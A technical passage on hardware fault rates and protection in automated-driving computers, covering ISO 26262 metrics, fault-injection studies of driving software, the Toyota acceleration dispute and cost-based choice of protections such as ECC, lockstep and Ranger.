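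Without measurements, companies use a default. Texas Instruments (2020), in its safety documentation for car-network chips, assumes that 50% of transient faults in memory and digital logic are safe and that no other faults are. If the base rate is 1,000 FIT and every fault that isn't safe could violate the goal, this default leaves 500 FIT, so the safety mechanisms must catch 98% of those faults to reach 10 FIT. If measurements show a factor of 10%, 100 FIT remain and the mechanisms need to catch only 90%.

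According to Rajaram, ISO 26262 does not allow companies to reduce the *base* rate of soft errors to account for the AVF or error-correcting circuits. However, ISO's non-binding guidance on semiconductors, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 11* (2018), allows a safety analysis to take account of masking elsewhere in the system if the company can justify it. The two positions are compatible if engineers report the full raw rate first and then classify masked faults as safe.

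Suppose again that the raw rate is 1,000 FIT, the factor is 10% and the safety mechanisms catch 90% of the remaining faults. The residual rate is 10 FIT and the SPFM is 1 − 10/1,000, or 99%. An engineer who used the factor to reduce the base rate to 100 FIT first would get the same 10 FIT but an SPFM of only 90%. If the engineer then applied the factor again, the residual rate would appear to be 1 FIT.

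Coverage can cause a similar mistake. If testers measure the factor with error correction and a backup computer running in the simulation, the result already includes the benefit of both, and multiplying by (1 − coverage) would count that benefit twice.

The hazard-level AVF raises a harder problem here because it depends on traffic. A burst of false throttle on an empty road leads to no hazard, so the factor counts it as harmless, but it may still violate a safety goal such as "prevent unintended acceleration". The company already allowed for empty roads when it rated exposure, so leaving the fault out of the PMHF may count them twice. In the power-steering example, by contrast, unintended steering assistance counts as a hazard whatever the traffic. To use the hazard-level factor, a company would have to persuade its assessor that the ASIL doesn't already account for the same harmless situations.

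### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a driving computer has unprotected transient faults at a rate of 1,000 FIT, an invented figure, and that these faults have the same effects as those Jha and colleagues injected into DriveAV's GPU computations. In those experiments, 2,400 runs produced no hazards, and 7.35% of the faults caused a crash or hang.

| Outcome | Share of faults | Rate |
|---|---|---|
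| Hazard from a silent error | at most 0.125% (95% upper bound) | at most 1.25 FIT |
| Software crash or hang | 7.35% | 73.5 FIT |
| ASIL D limit, for comparison | | 10 FIT |

If silent errors account for 1.25 FIT of the limit, that leaves 8.75 FIT for crashes and hangs that the car fails to handle safely. That is 11.9% of the 73.5 FIT of crashes and hangs, so the car must handle about 88% of them safely. Even if engineers eliminated every hazardous silent error, the requirement would fall only to 86%. A backup that safely handled 99% of crashes and hangs would bring the total hazardous failure rate, including silent errors, to about 2 FIT. In this example, a dependable backup helps much more than further masking of silent errors.

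A calculation limited to silent errors would miss crashes. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots (2021)* calculates a chip's failure rate by multiplying each component's size, raw fault rate and share of faults that cause silent corruption. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator (2024)* also leaves out crashes when it translates the ASIL D limit into a maximum of one silent error in roughly 4 to 10 quadrillion runs of a neural network, depending on the chip's size. Such limits are useful to a chip designer, but someone else has to account for the crashes.

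The backup must also act in time. In the earlier example of a lasting throttle fault with only 2 metres to spare, a backup that took a second to respond would be too late.

The backup can fail too. Suppose it has 1,000 FIT of undetected permanent faults and the car runs for 9,500 hours in its life, which In Compliance uses as a typical figure. On average, the chance that the backup has already failed when the main computer crashes is ½ × 0.000001 × 9,500, or about 0.5%. This adds only 0.35 FIT to the total, provided the two computers fail independently. That assumption would be wrong if they shared a power supply or a software bug, and In Compliance warns that analysts tend to treat events as independent when they are not.

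### What would change the result

The DriveAV tests covered only three motorway scenarios. The bound of 1.25 FIT is valid only if the 2,400 runs are independent draws from all driving, so the true rate in city traffic could be well above it.

The shares also come from faults injected into live data, which overstates the crash rate because some raw faults never reach the result of an instruction. If only 5% did, as in an earlier invented example, the crash rate would fall from 73.5 to 3.7 FIT and the computer would meet the limit without a backup. But 3.7 FIT would be too low, because the injector also leaves out faults in control circuits, which can crash a chip without passing through an instruction's result. No published test of DriveAV shows how far these two errors offset each other.

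The raw rate depends on the chip and the car's location. Texas Instruments (2021) bases its estimates on the neutron flux at sea level in New York City, and uses packaging that emits few alpha particles. If neutrons cause all 1,000 FIT in the example, the rate in Denver would be 3,000 to 5,000 FIT. The backup would then have to handle 97% to 99% of crashes instead of 88%.

The definition of a violation matters just as much. In the DriveFI tests, 1.93% of the GPU faults silently led to a wrong actuator command, which is 19.3 FIT in this example. If an assessor counted every wrong command as a violation, the computer would exceed 10 FIT even with a perfect backup, and masking silent errors would become essential. That would be too strict, because fresh data soon corrects many wrong commands. A company therefore needs to define in advance how large a wrong command must be, and how long it must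 last, to violate the safety goal.

### Why software has no failure rate in the standard

The calculation excludes software bugs because ISO 26262 treats them as systematic faults, which come from a mistake in design, development or manufacturing. Rajaram gives the example of a car designed with square wheels. It doesn't fail at random, so a failure rate is the wrong way to describe the problem. Rajaram also counts bit flips caused by electromagnetic interference as systematic and excludes them, because good design can prevent them.

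A neural network, for example, can fail to recognise a cyclist because it was poorly trained, which is a systematic fault, or because a particle flipped a bit in one of its weights, which is a random fault. Only the random fault belongs in the calculation.

For systematic faults, the standard prescribes methods of work. *An Analysis of ISO 26262 (2017)* explains that Part 6, on software, grades each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the ASIL. For handling errors in an ASIL C system, the only highly recommended mechanism is graceful degradation (continuing with reduced functions). For ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended. A company shows compliance by following such methods and testing the result, without estimating how many bugs remain.

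A conditional factor may still be worth estimating, because a bug that strikes at unpredictable moments affects a passenger much as a random fault does. Suppose a bug takes effect once in 10,000 hours and 1% of those occasions lead to a hazard. That is one hazard in a million hours, or 1,000 FIT, which is a hundred times the ASIL D limit for hardware. A standard that limits hardware faults to 10 FIT but sets no number for bugs may lead a company to put too much effort into the smaller risk.

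The objection is that nobody knows the inputs. Engineers would fix a bug if they knew it took effect every 10,000 hours, and they can't count the bugs they haven't found. In Compliance says that probabilistic methods cannot model systematic failures, and that trying to do so may lead analysts to overlook important ones. Measuring the overall rate on the road is not much easier. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 10 FIT, a company would need about 300 million hours of driving without a hazard, or more than 340 years for 100 cars running day and night. Each software update could make the evidence out of date.

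The objection rules out adding software to the PMHF. The conditional factor can still help a company decide which modules to test most thoroughly, because it doesn't require an estimate of how many bugs exist.

The next edition of the standard is unlikely to change this division soon. Omnex, a training company, expects a second draft in the last quarter of 2026 and publication in the second quarter of 2028 (*Automotive Standards Update*, 2026), later than the 2027 date in UL's *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024). *Road vehicles*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN, says that work on the new Part 11 began in October 2024 and lists the part as a working draft. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, on production and operation, is also still a working draft.

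UL expects the new edition to adapt Part 6 to machine learning and add guidance on training data. The edition must also agree with ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's December 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. These changes extend the standard's approach of prescribing good methods. Omnex lists gaps the committees still have to fill, including how to validate neural networks and how to measure whether a set of test scenarios is complete.

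### What road data can check

Companies that test automated cars in California have had to report disengagements, in which control passes from the software to the human driver. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, analysed reports from September 2014 to November 2016, which covered 144 cars from 12 manufacturers, 1,116,605 miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. They attributed 64% of the disengagements to machine learning, which leaves 36% for other causes, including problems in the computing system.

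The categories are broad. One Nissan entry in the computing category reads "Software module froze", and a Volkswagen entry reads "watchdog error", meaning a timer detected that a program had stopped responding. A bug or a bit flip could have caused either. The machine-learning category includes a Waymo disengagement for "a recklessly behaving road user".

The total is also a poor guide to the average mile. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz reported nearly two thirds of the disengagements but drove only 0.4% of the miles, while Waymo drove 95% of the miles and reported 9% of the disengagements. The split between machine learning and computing therefore mostly reflects a few prototypes that rarely drove far without a disengagement.

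Such data are of little use for checking the 73.5 FIT of crashes in the example. If the cars averaged 30 miles per hour, they drove for about 37,000 hours. At 73.5 FIT, the chance of a crash from a transient fault in that time is about 0.3%. The 36% of disengagements not due to machine learning occurred about once every 19 hours, roughly 700,000 times the assumed crash rate. Transient faults at anything like the assumed rate would be impossible to pick out among them. The reports also can't supply a vulnerability factor, because nobody records the faults that had no effect.

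Counts of accidents and disengagements give a rough indication of how well a human backup works. There was one accident for every 127 disengagements, so more than 99% ended without one. Waymo alone had 25 accidents and 464 disengagements, or about one for every 19. Both ratios are hard to compare with the 88% in the example because trained test drivers often took over as a precaution, when the car might not have been in danger.

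Trends need similar caution. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems (2021)* reports that the lowest disengagement rate of any manufacturer fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. But drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a car, even if the car hasn't improved, and manufacturers report disengagements differently.

### The Toyota dispute

People arguing publicly about bit flips in cars often cite Toyota, which recalled millions of vehicles from 2009 onwards after reports of unintended acceleration. The evidence that hardware failures were to blame is less conclusive than New Electronics' *Hardware progress* suggests when it calls the case a well-known example of what such failures can do.

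The US road-safety regulator asked NASA engineers to examine Toyota's electronic throttle control. In 2011 the engineers reported finding no electronic fault that could cause dangerous, high-speed unintended acceleration, but added that this did not prove such a fault was impossible. The regulator identified two mechanical causes, pedals that stuck and pedals that caught on floor mats.

In 2013, an Oklahoma jury considered the crash of a 2005 Camry that had killed a passenger. Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that a single bit flip in memory could stop one of the program's tasks and leave the driver unable to control the throttle. He also testified that the memory lacked the error correction NASA had believed it had. Toyota denied that its electronics were to blame. The jury found against the company, which settled before jurors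 could decide on punitive damages.

Barr's testimony described what a particular bit flip could do, but it did not establish how often that flip occurs or that it occurred in this car. At 0.01 FIT per bit, the upper end of the 2003 range, a particular bit would flip about once in 200 years across a million cars each driven 500 hours a year. If a thousand different bits could have the same effect, the fleet would have about five such flips a year. A jury can't check afterwards whether one of them caused a crash, because the wrong value disappears when the computer overwrites it or loses power.

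## Choosing which components to harden

If a driving computer's hazard rate is above its target, engineers have to decide which parts to protect, since protecting everything would usually cost too much. The best first purchase is the one that removes the most hazards for its price:

hazard rate removed per unit of cost = raw fault rate × hazard-level AVF × share of hazardous faults caught ÷ cost

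The table applies this rule to four components, with invented numbers. Rates are in FIT (failures per billion hours).

| Component | Raw fault rate | Hazard-level AVF | Hazard rate | Share caught | Rate removed | Cost per car | Removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control processor | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 95% | 0.19 | $1 | 0.19 |
| GPU arithmetic units | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | $90 | 0.05 |
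| Memory for network weights | 2,000 | 0.2% | 4 | 95% | 3.8 | $4 | 0.95 |
| Camera processor | 300 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 80% | 0.24 | $3 | 0.08 |

The control processor has by far the highest vulnerability factor, but so few faults strike it that protecting it removes only 0.19 FIT. The GPU has the highest hazard rate, but protecting it is expensive. Protecting the memory gives the most benefit per dollar, five times as much as protecting the next-best component.

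The choice of components depends on the target as well as the values in the last column. The four hazard rates add up to 9.5 FIT. Suppose the computer's share of the ASIL D limit is 2 FIT. Protecting everything except the GPU leaves 5.3 FIT, so the GPU needs protection even though it ranks last by value. Protecting only the memory and the GPU leaves 1.2 FIT, which meets the target. Buying protections strictly in order of value would add $4 for two that the car doesn't need.

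A very good ratio can also come with a tiny benefit. A spare copy of the 50 most important weights in openpilot's network would take up 200 bytes but prevent only about one hazard in 13,000.

Engineers should recalculate the table after adding each protection, because protections overlap. If a check on the car's final commands already caught 87% of the hazards caused by memory faults, error correction could remove only about 0.5 FIT instead of 3.8.

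Wan and colleagues consider the delay and energy use that a protection adds, as well as its price. Their example vehicle travels at 5.6 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and takes an average of 164 milliseconds to compute a response, so it can avoid objects at least 5 metres away. A protection that doubled the computing time would add 0.9 metres to that distance, or 5.5 metres at the motorway speed of 33.5 m/s. A slow protection can therefore raise the hazard-level AVF of every other component, because it uses up the margin that makes their faults harmless. The same vehicle runs for 7.7 hours on a charge, which would fall to 6.3 hours if a second computer doubled the 175 watts that automated driving consumes.

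### What the main protections cost and catch

Error-correcting code (ECC) is usually the cheapest protection for memory. The common version stores 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, which makes the memory 12.5% larger. It corrects single bit flips without interrupting the drive. It can detect double flips but not correct them, so the system must respond in another way, such as by reloading the network's weights from storage. Triple flips, which ECC can miss, caused more hazards than double flips when Schmedding and colleagues tested important weights of the LBC driving network.

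For processors, the standard protection is lockstep. Two cores run the same instructions, and a circuit compares their results and raises an alarm if they differ. NVIDIA's Orin chip allows this duplication, according to Wan and colleagues, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving chip has a second copy of all its processing logic as a backup. Duplication adds almost no delay, but it more than doubles the chip area and energy. A mismatch between two copies also doesn't identify which one is wrong. A third copy allows a majority vote but requires still more area and energy.

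Comparing the results of two cores that run the same program won't reveal a fault that causes the same error in both. *SafeDM* gives the example of a dip in the supply voltage, which can affect both cores in the same way if they are in the same state at that moment. The paper proposes a circuit that measures how much the two cores' data and instructions differ, which shows when they are too alike for the comparison to be reliable.

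Lockstep can also be too sensitive. Suppose 2% of faults change a result that the circuit compares, but only 0.1% would have led to a hazard. Lockstep then raises 20 alarms for each hazard it prevents. If every alarm stops the car and one stop in 100 is itself dangerous, the stops cause one hazard for every five they prevent. Jha and colleagues argue more generally that detecting harmless errors takes cars out of service without making them safer.

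Software can do some of the checking without extra hardware. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos tested a method that runs instructions twice and stores numbers as multiples of a constant. If the constant is 7, for example, the program stores 5 as 35, and flipping any one bit of 35 gives a number that isn't a multiple of 7. As with their hashing program, software-level tests made the method look much better than it was. In an image-smoothing program, the method cut the program vulnerability factor from 62.5% to 18.4%, but the full AVF rose from 3.1% to 3.4% and the program took 2.5 times as long to run.

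This is partly because the method protects only the program's own code. The hashing program spent 19.5% of its running time handing control to the operating system, where the duplicate instructions gave no protection.

Duplication makes more sense for short pieces of code that directly affect the car. The three control programs that Wan and colleagues measured in Autoware would together add less than 0.3 milliseconds if they ran twice. Running camera-based object detection twice would add 42.2 milliseconds, which is more than the 33 milliseconds a car has for classifying each camera frame, according to an estimate in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020).

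That paper proposes Ranger, a lower-overhead protection for neural networks that limits the values inside them. Engineers first record the smallest and largest values that each protected layer produces in fault-free runs. While the car is driving, the software replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit. If a layer's values normally lie between 0 and 8 and a flipped exponent bit produces a 30-digit number, the next layer receives 8. That value is still wrong, but the rest of the network can often tolerate it.

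Schmedding and colleagues added Ranger to LBC and tested it on four damaged versions of the network:

| Layer with the damaged weight | Runs with an accident, without Ranger | Runs with an accident, with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 100% | 100% |
| 38 | 84.7% | 78.4% |

Layers 37 and 38 are at the end of the network, so few later layers can dilute a value that Ranger has limited before it reaches the car's planned path. Each row covers only one damaged network, so these are not average rates for whole layers. In a broader test on the 500 most important weights, Ranger helped on all three types of road and in every kind of weather. It helped most in cloudy weather, where the experimenters had recorded the normal ranges. A car maker would need to record them in many conditions.

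### Comparing successive outputs

DiverseAV, which Jha and colleagues presented in 2022, runs two copies of the driving software and sends them alternate camera frames. The road looks much the same from one frame to the next, so the copies should produce similar throttle, brake and steering commands, and a large difference suggests a fault.

Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, but many of their bits differ. For example, if a grey pixel brightens from 95 to 96 in each of its three colours, 18 of its 24 bits change. This helps to detect permanent faults, because a broken circuit that both copies use will usually corrupt their commands in different ways when they process different bits. A transient fault normally affects only one copy.

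Each copy processes half the frames, so one processor can run both, but together they need twice the memory of a single copy. Full duplication needs twice as many processors as well. In tests with GPU faults, DiverseAV detected 87% of the safety-critical faults, and 87% of its alarms were correct. A simpler detector, which looked for sudden changes in the commands from a single copy, detected 52%, and only 17% of its alarms were correct. DiverseAV raised no alarms in fault-free runs.

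In the invented example, suppose DiverseAV cost $30 and caught 87% of the GPU's hazardous faults. The benefit would be 0.145 FIT per dollar instead of 0.05, and the GPU would move from last place to third. Engineers should therefore rank pairs of component and protection, since a component may rank low only because they considered an expensive way to protect it.

Each copy in DiverseAV receives new data half as often, which could reduce safety in fast-changing traffic, although Jha and colleagues saw no such effect in their scenarios. DiverseAV only detects faults, so the car still needs a backup system that can bring it to a safe state.

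### A different module for the same danger

Engineers can also protect a module by adding one that does a different job but covers the same danger. DriveAV has a neural network that detects free space on the road, separately from the software that identifies obstacles. When Jha and colleagues deleted obstacles from the software's data, the free-space detector helped keep the car safe because it still showed that the space ahead was not clear. Apollo had no such detector and was more vulnerable to the same fault.

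This protection doesn't require a second copy of the whole obstacle-detection system. It may also help with software bugs and training mistakes, which two identical copies would share. However, both networks may use the same cameras and GPU, so a fault in that hardware could affect both networks.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the detector. Jha and colleagues also credit DriveAV's tracking of obstacles over time and the different scenes, since DriveAV was tested on motorways and Apollo in town. A direct test would repeat the DriveAV runs with the detector switched off.

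A separate monitor can do a similar job. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes one that checks the perception software's output for errors in the speed and position of objects. The monitor reliably detected errors large enough to be dangerous in realistic situations. A complete second perception system could provide more protection, but would need much more computing power and could have the usual weaknesses of machine learning.

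### Protecting modules in proportion to their vulnerability

Wan and colleagues argue that car makers waste resources when they apply the same protection to all driving software. They propose hardware protection, such as duplicate processors, for the most vulnerable modules, which are planning and control, and cheaper software checks for sensing, localization and perception.

In simulated drones, Wan and colleagues found the same pattern as in Autoware. Sensing and perception took 79% of the computing time, but faults in planning and control caused mission failures more than twice as often on average.

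This proposal can agree with the ranking rule even though it leaves out how many faults strike each module. Suppose the number of faults that strike a program is proportional to its running time, and the protection is to run the program twice. The extra computing time is also proportional to the running time, so the running time cancels out. The ranking then depends only on the factor and the share of faults that the protection catches.

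Even then, protecting the most vulnerable program may not remove much risk. Errors in Autoware's last control program changed the final output 80.2% of the time, but object detection runs for more than 400 times as long. If errors in object detection changed the output only 2% of the time (an invented figure), they would still cause at least ten times as many wrong outputs as errors in the control program. Protecting the control program first is sensible because it takes few resources, but the perception software may also need protection to meet the target. Engineers would also need to know how likely each wrong output is to lead to a hazard, which the Autoware tests did not measure.

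### Comparing whole architectures

Designers can also choose protection at the level of the whole driving system. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision.

| Design | Main parts | Response when a part fails |
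|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy | Three complete driving systems with different software, and voters that look for a majority | Keeps driving while the voters can still choose an output |
| Channel-wise checking | A main system and a backup, with one monitor checking both | Stops after any single detected failure |
| Layer-wise checking | A main system and a backup, each with its own checker | Stops if the main system or its checker fails, but keeps driving if only the backup fails |
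| AD-EYE | A main system, a unit that sets limits on its behaviour, and a backup that nothing checks | Stops after a detected failure |

Drago and colleagues calculated how each design would deteriorate if every complex part failed at a rate of 10,000 FIT, with no repairs. They did not inject faults. In the main comparison, 30% of failed parts produced dangerous outputs and the rest produced no output. If no part could provide a usable command, the car carried out a pre-planned emergency stop, which succeeded 85% of the time.

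Layer-wise checking was the safest design over periods of up to 35,000 hours. Triple redundancy kept the car running longest, as long as its three systems rarely disagreed. With no time limit, AD-EYE was the most likely to end in a safe stop, because designs that keep the car driving after a failure leave more time for another. The result for limited periods is more relevant to a car, which typically runs for about 9,500 hours in its life and receives repairs.

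Triple redundancy can also create hazards. The three systems use different software, so they may choose different but equally safe paths. In the worst case that Drago and colleagues considered, this left the voters without a majority once in 10,000 hours. If 15% of the resulting emergency stops fail, disagreements alone cause 15,000 FIT of dangerous failures, even when all the hardware is working. This version was the least safe of all the designs.

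Fault injection could supply some of the numbers the model has to assume. In the DriveFI tests on DriveAV, silently corrupted commands made up 21% of failures, if we also count crashes and hangs as failures. The share of failures that produced dangerous outputs would be lower, since none of the corrupted commands caused a hazard. Drago and colleagues tested shares from 10% to 50%, and higher shares made layer-wise checking noticeably more likely to end in a dangerous failure over an unlimited time.

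Nobody has checked these results against real cars. The model also gives every complex part the same failure rate, although a checker may be much simpler than the system it checks. The comparison is more useful for understanding the trade-off between stopping early and continuing to drive than for predicting a car's failure rate.

### When rankings disagree

The DriveFI study ranked Apollo's outputs in two ways, and the rankings are almost exact opposites. One ranking uses the module vulnerability factor (MVF), the share of fault-injected runs that fall outside the fault-free range. The other uses the Bayesian search for dangerous faults.

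| Output | MVF | Share of the 561 faults the search selected |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 46% | 1.4%, for leaving the lane |
| Lane classification | 43% | 2%, for leaving the lane |
| Obstacle classification | 10% | 15%, for collisions |
| Throttle | 7% | 24%, for collisions |

One reason is that the faults differed in length. The MVF campaigns included faults that lasted for 10 to 100 scenes, long enough for a steering error to carry the car sideways. The search considered faults that lasted for one scene and predicted their effects only as far as the next scene. In that time, a burst of throttle can be dangerous if a pedestrian is just ahead, but a steering error seldom takes the car out of its lane.

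The rankings are also based on different outcomes. The MVF counts any unusual movement. Apollo's position in the lane varied very little without faults, so in the scenario with detailed results, a steering fault had to take the car only about 3 centimetres further from the lane centre than in a typical golden run to count. A throttle fault had to bring it about 2.5 metres closer to an obstacle. The search selected only faults predicted to use up the car's whole safety margin.

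The search's percentages also depend on the test scenarios. Jha and colleagues found no critical faults in one of the three Apollo scenarios, where all the other vehicles were in a different lane. The ranking therefore comes from the other two, and 95% of the resulting hazards were collisions with pedestrians. Steering would probably have ranked higher in scenarios with more bends and fewer pedestrians.

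The MVF is more useful for deciding which outputs to monitor for lasting faults, such as permanent defects and software bugs, while the search is more useful for deciding which commands to check just before they reach the actuators and which scenes to use in later tests. For instance, the search results suggest checking sudden increases in throttle when a pedestrian is nearby.

To decide how to spend a hardware budget, engineers need to know how much each protection would reduce the hazard rate and what it would cost. Neither ranking is a good guide to this decision, because neither includes how often hardware faults would corrupt each output.

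### Why a lower percentage can mean more failures

Protection often needs extra memory or running time, which exposes the component to more faults. Suppose a component has a raw fault rate of 100 FIT and a vulnerability factor of 10%, so its failure rate is 10 FIT. If protection reduces the factor to 6% but doubles the exposure to faults, the failure rate rises to 200 × 0.06, or 12 FIT, even though the factor is lower.

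Schirmeier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small program that stores the word "Hi" and sends it out. The program uses 16 bits of memory for eight clock cycles, so there are 128 possible bit flips, and 48 of them (37.5%) corrupt the output. They then add four instructions at the start that do nothing. There are now 192 possible flips, but the same 48 are harmful, so the share falls to 25%. Adding more of these instructions would bring the share arbitrarily close to zero without preventing any failures.

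They found the same effect in a real protection method that uses checksums and a second copy of important data. They tested it on two small programs:

| | First program (BIN_SEM2) | Second program (SYNC2) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults that cause a failure, before | 12.03% | 12.93% |
| Share of faults that cause a failure, after | 0.01% | 1.24% |
| Change in running time | Almost none | 32 times as long |
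| Change in memory used | 20% more | 88% more |
| Change in the number of harmful faults | About 1,600 times fewer | 5.9 times more |

In SYNC2, the method's extra time and memory increased the number of possible faults about 61-fold, which far outweighed the tenfold fall in the percentage. The percentages alone misleadingly suggest that the method works well in both programs. Schirmeier and colleagues also cite work by Shrivastava and others in which five published methods for checking the order of a program's instructions made systems more vulnerable.

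Their remedy is to compare the total number of harmful faults instead of the percentages. If testers inject only a sample, they scale the result up to the full list of possible faults:

extrapolated failure count = number of possible faults × failures in the sample ÷ number of faults in the sample

Protection helps only if this count falls. The comparison assumes that every possible fault on both lists is equally likely.

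For a car, the equivalent is the hazard rate in FIT, summed over every component, including any new hardware. Both versions must complete the same drives, because a longer program doesn't make a journey longer. If testers calculate the factor over the whole of an unchanged chip for the whole drive, they can compare the percentages directly. That comparison can mislead if they include only the memory and time that each version of the software uses, or if the protection adds hardware.

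### Testing the protected car

After adding protection, testers need to repeat the campaign on the changed system. A quick first step is to replay the faults that caused hazards before. If there were 96 of them and each run takes five minutes, replaying them all once takes eight hours. Results can vary between runs, so it is worth replaying each fault several times, with and without the protection.

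A replay can't reveal new hazards that the protection creates, so testers also need new golden runs and a new random sample. The golden runs show whether the protection raises false alarms or slows the software enough to reduce the car's margin. The random sample should come from a new list of possible faults that includes the added hardware and software. If the original campaign had 96,000 runs and the protection removes 90% of the hazards, another 96,000 runs should produce about ten hazards, which is enough to show a large improvement but too few to measure the new factor precisely.

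The new list should include faults in ECC check bits, in the circuit that compares two lockstep cores, and in any voter or monitor. If the comparison circuit always reports a difference, it may stop a healthy car in traffic. A circuit that always reports agreement has no effect until another component fails, so some runs need to start with the circuit already broken and then inject a fault into one of the cores.
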